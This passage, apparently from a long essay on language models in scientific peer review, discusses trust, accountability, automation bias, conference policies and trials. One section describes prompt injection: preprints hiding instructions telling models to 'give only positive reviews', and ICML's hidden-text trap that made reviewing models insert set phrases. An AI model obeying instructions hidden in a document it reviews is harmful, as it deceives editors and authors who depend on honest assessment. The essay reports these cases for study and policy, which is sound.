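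Readers of a peer-reviewed paper rely on the reviewers' opinion of it as well as on its authors. They are like the patient Hardwig described, who cannot judge a heart specialist and so relies on other doctors' opinion of the specialist. If a reviewer recommends a paper without reading it, the authors may still be right, but readers will falsely believe that someone independent has examined the work.

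Hardwig also explained why an expert's character matters more to readers who can't follow the expert's argument than to other experts, who can test it. Those readers can still ask whether the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. They could ask comparable questions about a model, such as who sells it and how often it is wrong. So nothing in Hardwig's account yet shows that the reviewer has to be a person rather than a model with a good record.

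### Relying on something and trusting someone

Critics of delegation also need the distinction that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) between trusting people and merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were relying only on his habits. For Baier, trusting people means depending on their goodwill. Customers can rely on a shopkeeper's fear of losing money to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and they may also trust the shopkeeper not to want them harmed.

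Baier thought of trust as letting another person look after something one cares about, with some discretion over how they do it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because they think it would look better has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to them, even if they mean well.

Reviewers have a good deal of discretion over which parts of a paper to read closely and how serious a flaw must be to justify rejection. Authors also entrust them with unpublished ideas. On Baier's account, a reviewer who pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot is rather like a babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery. The reviewer has exceeded what they were trusted to do, even if the chatbot helps them write a better report.

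But science may need less trust than this suggests. In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) argues that scientists can work together while merely relying on one another. Unlike Baier, Machery uses "trust" to mean acting on the assumption that colleagues do have good reasons for what they report. Relying on them means assuming only that they can report on the basis of good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager relies on hitters in this way, since even the best miss more often than they hit. Machery thinks reliance is justified when there are genuine signs of competence and good intentions. After a senior scientist discovered that a junior colleague she had trusted had invented the data behind an exciting result, Machery argues, she could carry on with her research by relying on colleagues who showed these signs.

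A model may not satisfy even this weaker condition, since it is doubtful that a model tries to do anything in Machery's sense. The condition matters for people because they can be competent and still cheat. But if someone has repeatedly tested a tool on the kind of work it will do, the tests seem to provide much of the assurance that evidence of good intentions provides about a colleague. Baghramian and Panizza, in *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, sort theories of trust into predictive, normative and combined ones. Roughly, trusting someone to do something means expecting that they will do it, on a predictive theory, or holding them to it, on a normative one. A model can meet the predictive standard, but it is hard to see what holding a model to a promise would involve.

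### Levy on trust and commitment

Neil Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, applies these ideas to peer review. Reviewers trust authors to have used the methods they describe, editors trust reviewers to read carefully, and readers trust that all this happened. Nobody could check some results even with unlimited time, because they depend on a scientific model that has developed over many years and that no one can verify.

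Levy's test case is a hoax from 2017 and 2018, in which three authors sent 20 papers that they considered absurd to journals in fields such as gender studies. When journalists' questions ended the project, the journals had accepted seven and rejected six. Levy disagrees with the many people who concluded that the reviewers had been too trusting. Reviewers who look for deception can find signs of it in almost any paper, Levy argues, so they would reject honest work too. This would most hurt people whose word already counts for less than it should. Levy therefore recommends that reviewers trust by default until fraud becomes so common that trust does more harm than good.

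No one knows how close undisclosed reviewing by models has brought peer review to that point. The AI-generated reports at ICLR 2026 aren't enough to determine this, because ICLR allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it.

Levy has also argued that authors who submit a paper vouch that it is worth a reader's time. Readers treat an author's confidence as evidence when deciding how hard to think about a paper, so authors must regard their argument as a serious contribution. They don't have to believe its conclusion, and a philosopher may defend the view that mind and body are separate substances while admitting to finding it unconvincing. Levy also allows authors to sound somewhat more confident than they are, but if they exaggerate too much, readers who find out will feel betrayed.

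The same reasoning seems to apply to reviewers. An editor who receives a recommendation to reject a paper infers that someone who knows the subject has thought about the paper and reached that view. If the reviewer only passed on a model's recommendation, they have given the editor false evidence, even if the recommendation is right.

### The case that only a peer will do

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*, argues that no model can make this sort of commitment, because models have no stake in whether a finding is true, belong to no community of researchers, and "cannot be embarrassed to be wrong". Bhardwaj sees review as a conversation within a scientific community rather than a technical service.

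Bhardwaj argues in part that models string words together without understanding them and mostly repeat their training data. The case doesn't depend on this claim, which is its least convincing part, since models have found errors that experimenters planted in papers written after the models were trained.

An editor often can't tell whether a reviewer worked through the appendix or skipped it. Reviewers may still do the tedious part because they want to build on the result, care whether it is true, or would be ashamed if the editor noticed an obvious mistake. As far as anyone knows, a model has none of these motives. If it is careful in cases nobody has tested, that is due to its training and instructions.

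When a human reviewer's verdict seems wrong, authors and editors can question the reviewer, who may be persuaded. Bhardwaj asks what it would mean to persuade a bot, and whether authors would try as hard. If they didn't, papers might improve less in revision. Bhardwaj also asks whether the editor, the publisher or the company that sold the model would be responsible for a bad decision. If that is unclear, each of them can blame someone else.

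Finally, reviewers who belong to a field are subject to the standards they set, because their own papers go to the same pool of reviewers. Bhardwaj sees value even in some of the delays editors complain about. A report may be late because the reviewer is unsure, or won't accept a fashionable claim until the authors have done more work.

Bhardwaj accepts that models can help with paperwork and perhaps free reviewers for harder judgements, but doubts that their role will stay that limited for long. Once a reviewer pastes in a model's draft report with a few edits, it is hard to say where the reviewer's responsibility ends.

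### Things that answer to no one

Scientists already rely on many things that have no stake in the result. The physicists in Hardwig's example depended on cameras, particle counters and computers, and didn't need them to have one. Having no stake can even be an advantage, since a reviewer with a stake in a finding may be the author's rival. Bhardwaj concedes that ego and personal gain can bias human judgement.

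People can rely on a thermometer because someone has compared it with a known standard and measured its error. Planted errors provide such a standard for checks of soundness. If a model is tested on 300 papers with a certain kind of serious flaw and misses none of them, an editor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such flaws. An editor could run that test on a model in a day, but no human reviewer would agree to take it. Editors therefore hardly ever know an individual reviewer's error rate, and they rely on reputation and conscience partly because they have nothing better.

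Testing a reviewing model shows how reliable it is only to the extent that the test resembles real use. The result may stop holding when the company updates the model or when authors learn to write for it, and no such test exists for judgments of merit. A reviewer also has to decide what in a paper needs checking, whereas a thermometer's user decides what it measures. The comparison with instruments therefore works well for a tool that checks whether citations support the claims attached to them, but badly for a model asked whether to accept the paper.

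Another reply to Bhardwaj is that human reviewers, who are mostly anonymous, are barely accountable either. Turner has proposed using AI for quality control in peer review, and reports that the paper making this proposal had been in review for more than six months because at least one reviewer stopped responding after the authors sent a revision. The risk of embarrassment does not seem to have prevented this delay.

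Still, editors know who the reviewers are. An editorial in *Research and Science Today*, *"Give only a Positive Review". What does Peer Review still certify?* (2026), points out that journals introduced anonymity to protect reviewers' candour, which doesn't require excusing them from responsibility. An editor can stop inviting a careless reviewer. Conferences can do more, since their reviewers are usually also authors. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference may reject the papers of people who break its rules, and it keeps a list of their names that other conferences and journals can ask to see.

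These sanctions are weaker support for the critic than they seem, because they still work when a reviewer delegates. ICLR, for example, can punish a reviewer for a model's false statement just as it can for their own. But a reviewer who has signed a model's verdict can only take the blame for it. When the author replies, the reviewer can't say whether the reply meets the objection, because they didn't come up with the objection.

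An editor could show the model the author's reply, and the model might well change its verdict. But in the tests on novelty, models often changed their verdicts after merely being told what earlier reviewers had thought. A model that changes its verdict after seeing a reply may therefore be responding to pressure rather than to a good answer. Human reviewers also give in to pressure, but an editor can at least ask them why they changed their minds.

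### What an editor can answer for

Turner wants an accountable editor to decide what is published, and describes one arrangement that King and Worthington sketched. Journals would publish an official prompt, and authors would submit the resulting AI report with a letter explaining where they disagreed with it. The editor would read both, along with a second AI report from a secret prompt, and call in human reviewers for hard cases.

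This answers Bhardwaj's question about who is responsible. The editor chose the process and made the decision, whoever or whatever wrote the reports. But editors can answer for a process without being able to answer for a particular verdict. They can defend relying on a model if they have evidence of how often it is right, but to defend rejecting a particular paper, they have to understand what is wrong with it. Editors ask for reports largely because they don't know every subject their journal covers, and an editor who takes a model's word on an unfamiliar subject can explain the verdict no better than the reviewer who signed one without reading it. Turner seems to recognise this, since the editor in Turner's account can still consult human reviewers.

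Whether a measured error rate could replace a responsible person depends on what people want from the reviewer.

| What people depend on a reviewer for | Would a known error rate be enough? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong numbers, false citations and faulty steps | Mostly, if the tests resemble real submissions | Someone who keeps testing the tool |
| Judging whether the paper matters | No, because nobody knows the right answer yet | Someone who can give reasons and defend them |
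| Considering the author's reply | Only in part | Someone who understands the objection well enough to withdraw it |
| Keeping the manuscript confidential | No | A person or company that authors can hold to a promise |
| Reviewing in the way the journal says | No | Honesty from reviewers and the journal |

The person responsible for a verdict doesn't always have to be the one who wrote the report. A company can promise to keep manuscripts confidential, and an editor who has read a paper and knows the field can defend the decision about it. So the trust version of the erosion argument doesn't show that a human has to write every report. The argument is much more convincing when a reviewer signs a model's verdict and the editor follows it, because then nobody involved has formed a view of the paper.

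The editorial in *Research and Science Today* goes further and argues that peer review can now certify only that someone takes responsibility for a text. It recommends that journals verify who the authors are, ask to see their data and record who did what, and that careless reviewing have consequences. These measures are sensible, but responsibility is a poor substitute for soundness. A patient gains little from knowing that an honest, identifiable person is responsible for a mistaken trial. Responsibility helps readers mainly when it makes people more careful or gets mistakes corrected, and how much it does either is an empirical question.

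### When the label misdescribes the review

Suppose a journal's editors discover that all its reviewers secretly used the same model last year, and that every verdict was correct. The papers are as sound as readers believed, but readers were still misled, because they thought several experts had examined each one. The editors were misled too, since they counted two or three opinions where there may have been only one, and they had no chance to choose or test the model.

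This harm is separate from any loss of accuracy and has a different remedy. If the reviewers had disclosed that they used models, the editors could have decided how much weight to give the reports, and the journal could have told its readers. Secret use is therefore a reason to require disclosure, and only indirectly a reason to exclude models from reviewing.

ICML 2026 enforced such a rule. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that some senior researchers had told the organisers a complete ban was unrealistic, while others had said that reviewers who delegated their work were damaging authors' trust. So the conference let authors either require that their reviewers use no model or allow them to use one for understanding the paper and polishing the report. Reviewers whose own papers were under the ban had to be willing to review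 under it too. ICML's *LLM Policy* exempted ordinary search engines and spelling checkers from the ban. Reviewers stated which rule they preferred, and the organisers applied the ban only to those who had chosen it or had said that either rule would suit them.

ICML then used hidden text to detect reviews written by models, and explained the method afterwards. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any model that reviewed the paper to include both phrases. If a reviewer gave the file to a model and copied its answer, the phrases usually appeared in the report. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A given pair would appear by chance less than once in ten billion times, and the organisers put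 the probability of wrongly flagging even one report under the ban at 0.0001. A person also checked each flagged report, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

The organisers flagged and deleted 795 reports by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reports at the conference. They removed 51 reviewers altogether because more than half of their reports had been flagged. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for the right to submit papers, and the conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. It did so whether or not the co-authors knew how the reviewer had worked.

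The trap caught only careless reviewers, because word of it spread early and a reviewer could defeat it by deleting the hidden text or rewriting the model's answer. In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a model. The organisers flagged at most about 5% of the reports by reviewers under the ban, assuming those reviewers wrote at least a fifth of the conference's reports. Some of the difference must come from people who used a model in ways the trap could not detect, such as polishing a paragraph without uploading the paper.

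ICML's organisers punished reviewers for breaking an agreement, and said explicitly that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reports or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who obeyed the ban but barely read the paper would have escaped this check, though the conference has other rules against poor reviewing. The case shows that reviewers can be held to a promise about how they work.

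In an editorial in *Research and Science Today*, a teacher of academic integrity expressed concern about the method. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* had found at least 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling models to give only positive reviews. Less than a year later, a respected conference was using hidden instructions to catch reviewers. The editorial warns that institutions which copy their opponents' methods enter a technical contest they can't win.

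The two cases seem less alike than this suggests. Those who posted the preprints wanted a favourable verdict they had not earned, while ICML's hidden text could affect only reviewers who were breaking their word. Levy's worry about suspicion is more serious. Reviewers who know that any manuscript may contain a trap have less reason to feel trusted, even the great majority who keep to the rules. But if a conference never checks, authors have to trust a promise that quite a few reviewers admit to breaking. Checks by the organisers also spare authors and reviewers from having to suspect one another, and suspicion between them probably does the most damage.

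### A dispute among philosophers

Philosophy has had a smaller version of the same argument, set out in *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* on Daily Nous, a news site for the profession. A doctoral student submitted a paper to a well-known journal and received two reports. One recommended rejection, while the other was detailed and fairly positive, and suggested substantial revisions. The student appreciated both until someone remarked that the positive one sounded like AI. Detection tools also flagged it, but the student knew that these are unreliable, and nobody has confirmed the suspicion.

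A student who began to suspect that a model had written a journal's report felt cheated, though the report was no less useful. Anyone who wanted a model's feedback could ask for it directly, the student wrote, without waiting months for a journal to send it. Daily Nous argues that it is wrong to substitute other work for the reviewer's own. An editor asks a particular person for a review, and if that person signs a report written by a graduate student or a model, they are passing off that work as their own.

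One commenter, signing as R.R. Urmason, replied that reviewers should use the most reliable permitted means of finding errors, which sometimes includes AI. Another objected that editors consult reviewers for their own expertise, so a reviewer who knows of a better method should decline and recommend it to the editor. Urmason answered that a reviewer who checks a proof with software is still using their own judgement. By this point they were largely talking about different things, since Urmason was defending reviewers who use AI for assistance and the original complaint was about reviewers who delegate the review to it.

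The philosopher Brian Weatherson compared a ban to a speed limit, which may be the best policy even if some drivers could safely go faster, because too many others would misjudge their own ability. Similarly, allowing models might help a few careful reviewers write better reports but make the average report worse. Urmason thought a ban would mostly restrain conscientious reviewers, since lazy ones would write poor reports anyway. They disagreed about how many reviewers would slip from checking their work with a model to letting it do the work, and no one in the discussion had figures on that. Others blamed overwork and the lack of any reward for reviewing, but the obvious reply was that a busy person can decline the invitation.

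### What researchers want, and what the public might

Researchers are divided over AI-generated reviews. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews, and describe this as a majority consensus. That overstates the agreement, since 56% is a small majority and may include reviewers who were undecided.

The surveys behind ICML's rules found a similar split. One of them offered a complete ban as an option. As reviewers, about 40% of its respondents strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred being allowed to use a model. As authors, about half would have required the ban. Only 74 of the 500 people invited answered, so these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points even if the respondents were typical. Asked about writing, about 40% indicated that a ban on models would hamper them and might lead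 them to stop reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues also asked whether reviewers who preferred to use a model would obey a ban. They concluded that disobedience would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", but warned that people may describe themselves as more honest than they are.

Researchers may object to official AI reviews even if, like many respondents to the AAAI-26 survey, they think the reports are good. Someone can welcome a report as advice and still not want AI to decide whether their paper is accepted, just as a defendant might accept legal advice from a program but refuse to be tried by one.

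None of these surveys asked the public, so they don't test the claim that people outside science would believe its results less if models reviewed them. An experimenter could test it by giving people the same medical finding and telling some that two experts had approved it, others that a model had, and others that a model had approved it and a named editor had made the decision. The experimenter should also tell some of them how often each kind of reviewer misses serious errors. If trust in the model's verdict fell only among people who had not seen the error rates, publishing those rates might restore it. If it fell just as far among those who had, people would want something from review that accuracy alone does not provide.

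Even a large fall in trust would not show that either the public or the journals had made a mistake. People might also, with good reason, trust expert reviewers less if they learned how many errors those reviewers miss.

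## What happens to reviewers' own judgement when a model helps

Nearly every proposal for using language models in peer review keeps a human in charge, and many reviewers who turn to a model probably want only assistance. Whether they still judge the paper themselves depends on how the model's text affects their reading and thinking. Requiring a human name on the report can't control that, because someone can take responsibility for a verdict without having thought much about it.

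### How assistance becomes delegation

A reviewer who sees a model's draft before forming an opinion may find it hard to form a different one. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Automation bias is a related tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when one's own knowledge contradicts it. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, rank automation bias as perhaps the most serious worry about human oversight of models. They cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which even very experienced radiologists changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing an AI's suggestion. They also cite research linking the bias to mental load, so a reviewer with five reports due in a fortnight may be especially prone to it.

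A draft also directs the reviewer's attention to the weaknesses it lists. A reviewer can often check a listed weakness in minutes because they know where in the paper to look, but finding out whether the list is complete takes a full review. So a reviewer who only checks the draft will remove some of its mistaken criticisms but won't add the weaknesses it missed.

Suppose a model finds 60% of a paper's serious flaws and a reviewer working alone finds 30%, roughly the rates in the tests with planted errors. If the reviewer reads the paper first and the two miss flaws independently, together they find 72%. If the reviewer only checks the model's draft, the report contains at most 60%. That is still twice what the reviewer would have found alone, so even a reviewer who defers to a good model may judge soundness better than without one, though science loses whatever the reviewer knew that the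 model did not.

The evidence is less reassuring about judgements of merit. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the model kept giving low scores to some papers about risks and bias. A reviewer who starts from a model's draft could come to judge such papers harshly too, without noticing the draft's influence. Baumann and colleagues found that models' reports resembled one another, and they warn that the same could happen to reports whose final versions are written by people, if those people all consult similar models first.

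Reviewers can also stop reading the paper in full. ICML's more permissive rule for 2026 let reviewers use a model to understand a paper but not to suggest key points or an outline for the report. This protects the critique, but reviewers can still base it on a model's summary instead of their own reading. If the model misread a figure or overlooked a missing control group, a reviewer who relies on its summary probably won't notice the error.

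Porsdam Mann and colleagues estimate that checking and editing a model's draft might take a couple of hours, while writing a report from scratch takes anywhere from a handful to dozens of hours. But in the one experiment on reviewer training that timed them, reviewers spent a little under two hours in total on a manuscript, presumably much of it reading. Such reviewers have little drafting time to save, so if a model makes them much faster, they are probably reading less.

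A model can supply reasons for a verdict a reviewer has already reached. For *Fighting reviewer fatigue or amplifying bias?*, Hosseini and Horbach (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022 for a cynical review of an early paper on Covid-19 patients in Wuhan. The resulting review dismissed the paper as questionable research from China, with data the authors had probably cherry-picked. Three weeks later, the same request produced a refusal to be cynical and a list of possible limitations. A reviewer who disliked the paper could have signed the first review to support their own verdict, and the authors would have wasted time replying to objections that nobody held.

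Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a dilemma for human oversight. Overseers need enough expertise to evaluate the model's output, but if they have it, it isn't obvious why they need the model. Their answer is that evaluating work usually takes less effort than producing it, as when a supervisor checks a student's results. That is right when a reviewer is checking a criticism the model has made, but it is much less convincing when the model has missed one.

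### Feedback on a finished report

The order of work can matter, because a reviewer who has already written a report has an opinion to defend. The ICLR 2025 conference tested a system that commented on reports after reviewers had submitted them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. None of the reports in the first group were eligible for feedback, half were in the second, and all were in the third. An hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible report, the system posted its comments, usually three or four. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see them, and the reviewer could ignore them. The system gave feedback on 18,946 reports.

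The system looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It received the paper and the reviewer's report but not the scores, and its designers did not want it to add new ideas. It ran Claude Sonnet 3.5 in five roles. Two copies drafted comments separately, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked comments that, for instance, merely restated what the reviewer had written. Most of the system's comments asked reviewers to be more specific. It rarely told them they had misread the paper, because the designers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage before doing so.

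| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reports revised before authors saw them | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average growth in the report | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's response to it | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

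The 26.6% covers only reports that received feedback. The figures for length also include the roughly 16% of eligible reports that received no feedback, mostly because they didn't need it. The acceptance rates are for papers with no eligible reports and papers with at least one. Reports that reviewers revised after feedback grew by 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reports with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had picked those 100 from reports whose reviewers had taken up most of the suggestions, so the typical revision may have improved the report less.

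Feedback had no significant effect on the average change in scores or on acceptance. But with roughly 3,900 papers in one group and 7,700 in the other, the acceptance figures are compatible with anything from a very small fall to a rise of about three percentage points.

Three reviewers in the trial used the system's suggestions differently. The first had complained that some theorems needed a strong assumption. After the system suggested explaining why this was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier papers, described how they handled it, and recast the objection as a topic for future work. The second had asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. After the system flagged that the paper seemed to report this, the reviewer asked about a newer version of Llama instead. The third had objected that the paper covered only image classification. The system offered two questions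 for the authors, and the reviewer pasted in both word for word.

The first reviewer evidently thought again, but the third may not have, even though the report became more specific. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers took up 12,222 suggestions, but this total doesn't separate the suggestions that made reviewers think again from those that didn't. The longer discussions with authors are encouraging but have the same weakness, since a longer discussion isn't always a better one.

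The trial shows that a model can help reviewers express their criticisms more clearly without any large effect on their verdicts. A large effect was unlikely because the reviewers had already chosen their scores and the system did not comment on them. The trial doesn't show what happens when reviewers see a model's opinion before choosing their scores.

### When reviewers choose to use a model

In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied reviewers who used models on their own initiative at ICLR 2024. They ran a commercial detector, GPTZero, on all 28,028 reports. To correct for false positives, they subtracted the share it flagged among reports from years before ChatGPT, and estimated that 15.8% of the 2024 reports were AI-assisted.

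They then compared reports on the same paper, so that differences between papers could not explain the result. AI-assisted reports gave scores 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. When an AI-assisted report and a human one gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

To estimate the effect on acceptance, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted report with a paper that had none. The two papers had the same number of reports and identical scores on all but one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be matched with one whose human scores were 5, 6 and 7. The papers with an AI-assisted report were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Where the shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, near the threshold for acceptance, the difference was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%.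 If the effect is real, about one in twenty of the borderline papers with an AI-assisted report were accepted because of that report.

But comparing reports on the same paper doesn't control for differences between reviewers. Hurried or generous reviewers may be more likely to use a model, and they would have given higher scores anyway. The detector also can't distinguish a reviewer who used a model to polish a paragraph from one who took the score from it. So Russo Latona and colleagues have good evidence that AI-assisted reports gave higher scores, but weaker evidence that using a model raised them.

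Sharma and colleagues found the same leniency at ICLR 2024 and 2025, and some evidence about whether people were still judging. Reviewers who used models were far better at telling strong papers from weak ones than GPT-4o was by itself, so they can't all have been copying scores like its own. When reviewers' scores were equal, area chairs who used a model were more likely to accept a paper than those who didn't. GPT-4o by itself was much harsher, so if the area chairs had simply followed such a model, they should have accepted fewer papers. The area chairs may have used other models or instructions, though, so this is only indirect evidence of independent thought.

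ICML 2026 randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to either a ban on models or a rule allowing limited use. This let Kim and colleagues avoid the problem of different reviewers choosing different tools. The choice of rule had almost no effect on papers' scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence, but reports were 5.5% to 7% longer when limited use was allowed.

This is the best evidence that allowing limited assistance doesn't shift the results of a conference, but it shows less about how models affect the people who use them. Many reviewers ignored the ban, and others under the looser rule used no model. Judging by the results from Pangram's detector, the rule may have changed how reviewers wrote in only about 15% of reports. If using a model raised a score by 0.14 points, as at ICLR 2024, the average gap between the two groups would be about 0.02 points, which researchers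 would report as close to zero in almost any experiment.

Reviewers' judgement could also get worse without changing the average score. If they follow a model when it wrongly praises one paper and wrongly criticises another, the two errors may cancel out in the average.

### An experiment that recorded the conversations

NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that addresses some of these problems. For each paper assigned to a volunteer reviewer, the organisers randomly chose whether the reviewer worked without a model, could question one freely with little guidance, or could use one with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assessed the reports without knowing the condition. The organisers do not seem to have published any results by early December 2026.

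The condition can change from one paper to the next, so the organisers can compare reports by the same person with and without a model. The reviewers used a model built into the conference's website, which recorded every question and answer. With a detector, the organisers could only guess how a reviewer used a model, but from these records they could see whether the reviewer asked it to explain a step in a proof or to decide whether the paper was any good. If guided use led to better reports than free use, conferences would have a reason to supply tools as well as rules.

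The experiment is limited because its reviewers volunteered and knew that researchers would study their conversations, so they probably took more care than a reviewer alone with a chatbot the night before a deadline. Area chairs may also reward reports that look thorough, and they can't easily tell whether the reviewer would have noticed a flaw that the model missed.

Radiology suggests a more direct test. Researchers could give reviewers a paper with known flaws, along with a model's report that omits one of them and includes a false one. They would count how many reviewers found the omitted flaw and how many repeated the false one, and compare the results with those of reviewers who saw no report. Half the reviewers given the report could write down their own verdict before reading it, which would show whether the order matters.

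### What reviewers learn from reviewing

Even if a model improved every report, reviewers might learn less by doing less of the work. Hosseini and Horbach describe good reviewing as a skill that researchers acquire through practice, and doubt that new generations will acquire it if they share the task with automated tools. Verma points out that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing. They have the most to learn from it, but they are also short of time, which gives them a strong reason to hand it to a model.

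Reviewers learn things that they would not learn from reading published papers. A manuscript may contain mistakes that its authors will correct before publication, and the reviewer has to decide whether those mistakes justify rejection. At conferences such as ICLR, reviewers can also read one another's assessments. A newcomer who wanted to reject a paper for its small sample may find that a senior colleague thought the sample large enough for such a strong effect. Over many papers, newcomers learn what their field accepts, and sometimes they persuade senior colleagues to change it.

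Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods depend on exchanges like this, although he said little about how people come to belong to one. Hosseini and Horbach address part of that question. They argue that peer review helps define a scientific community and lets its members negotiate which methods and questions count as good science. A "peer" needs both expertise and membership, and they consider it unclear whether a model could have either. They also think reviewers might split into groups that use models openly, use them secretly, avoid them or have no access to them, and that members of one group might then discount the opinions of another.

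If newcomers mostly pass on a model's opinions, the senior colleague in the example is correcting a model that won't retain the correction instead of a newcomer who would have. The field's standards would then spread through whatever text the developers used in training. A model may reproduce those standards quite accurately, but only as they stood when that text was written, and researchers would have fewer occasions to argue about whether to change them.

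Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that the present system is poor at training reviewers' judgement. About 10% of reviewers do around half of all reviews, according to figures they cite from the reviewing service Publons, and junior researchers accept more invitations than senior ones. A tired postdoc reviewing a tenth manuscript while writing job applications may learn little from it. Researchers can also develop their judgement in journal clubs, at conferences and on grant panels.

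The point about the tenth manuscript is persuasive, but it doesn't apply to a reviewer's first. If reviewers learn the most from their early reports, journals could ask new reviewers to write those unaided and be less strict about models later. Journal clubs are only a partial substitute, since they usually discuss papers that a journal has already accepted, and their verdict doesn't affect whether a paper is published.

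### Is there evidence of lost skill?

The worry that reviewers will lose their skill rests mostly on analogy. The radiology experiment shows that experts defer to a machine while using it, not that they perform worse without it afterwards. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite more relevant research, which found that skilled pilots who rely too much on the autopilot can lose abilities they need in an emergency. But a pilot's skills include fast physical reactions that fade without practice, and it is hard to know how far the finding applies to reading a paper.

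None of the peer review experiments measured whether using a model changes reviewers' own judgement. The ICLR trial collected reports over four weeks, and the ICML experiment covered one conference. To find out, researchers would have to assign new reviewers at random to work with or without a model for a year or more, then test all of them without a model on papers with planted errors.

The argument also assumes that people get better at reviewing by doing it. Most researchers would say from experience that they do. But formal training has done little to improve reports in experiments, and critics who think practice works better should be able to show it. Until someone does, loss of skill is a plausible risk, but we don't know how large it is.

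Porsdam Mann and colleagues call the effect "recalibration" rather than loss. When calculators became common, people did less arithmetic by hand and had more attention for harder mathematics. Similarly, reviewers who leave formatting and literature searches to a model could think more about whether the methods make sense, and would learn new skills, such as directing a model and judging its output.

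The comparison with calculators works only for tasks that a model does almost perfectly. Someone who has forgotten long division loses little, because the calculator is right. Current models still miss many errors, and reviewers need their old skills to notice them. Tedious checking can also reveal deep problems. A reviewer who works through a table of results, for example, may discover that the main comparison is unfair.

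The risk is harder to manage because its effects would be delayed. Most senior reviewers learned to review without models, so panels could seem fully capable of supervising the models for years, and a conference that tested its reviewers today would find nothing wrong. If the next generation never learns to review without models, the weakness will appear only when the senior reviewers retire.

### Proposals for dividing the work

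Porsdam Mann and colleagues want journals to try models on narrow, supervised tasks and to judge the results against the documented record of human reviewers. They would require little oversight when a model checks formatting and citations, and more when it drafts a report for a person to edit. They recommend three measures against automation bias that researchers have studied in other fields: stressing accountability in reviewers' training, showing how confident the system is, and having it supply information instead of recommendations. Under the third measure, a reviewer might learn from the model that 40% of the patients had dropped out, but would decide alone how much that matters.

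This approach protects authors from delays and from errors that tired reviewers miss, and it sets a fair standard of comparison, but it depends on supervisors staying alert. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that reviewers who edit a model's draft keep clear authority over the decision. Their own evidence about radiologists casts doubt on this, because the radiologists also had authority over the diagnosis. Confidence scores help only if the model is right more often when its scores are high, and a journal would have to test that.

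Baumann and colleagues are stricter. They argue that today's models should not write reports until they preserve the variety of expert opinion and authors cannot raise their papers' scores without improving the science. Meeting these conditions would not be enough, because a community would still have to decide who is accountable and how much oversight it will trade for speed. They also ask that error-finding tools be proven accurate before they influence reviewers, citing false-positive rates as high as 35%. They accept help with tasks whose results a person can check quickly, such as spotting invented references.

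Waiting would protect independent opinions and make it harder for authors to tailor papers to one reader. It would also deprive journals of some very good reports. King and Worthington found that AI reports were better than those of well-paid experts, and a strict version of this policy would stop editors from commissioning them. Authors would lose less, because they can ask a model for comments before they submit.

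The condition about variety seems to justify less than a complete ban, because adding one labelled AI report to the human reviews, as AAAI-26 did, doesn't remove any human opinions. The condition about gaming is more demanding, and Hullman's objection that no system could fully meet it still stands. Neither condition sets a numerical threshold, so the ban could last as long as anyone wanted.

Hosseini and Horbach would have reviewers disclose which prompts they used and when, which parts of the manuscript they gave the model, and which ideas or sections of the report it influenced, while taking full responsibility for the result. Disclosure would help editors decide how much weight to give a report, and it would let researchers learn from experience. But it adds paperwork to an unpaid job, and reviewers may not know how the model influenced them. Someone who read a model's list of weaknesses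 before reading the paper can't reliably say which ones they would have found anyway.

Venues could also let reviewers use models freely but make them judge the paper first. The ICLR trial did this, and so does the plan for AAAI-27, under which reviewers see the AI report only after filing their own. This protects independent judgement better than the other approaches, and newcomers still get their practice. It takes more time, because reviewers do all the usual work and then read another report. They may also be slow to change their minds once they have committed to a view. At AAAI-26, only 13.8% of the committee members who answered Biswas and colleagues' survey said that the AI report had changed their evaluation or interpretation. An area chair would therefore have to make sure that a good late objection got an answer.

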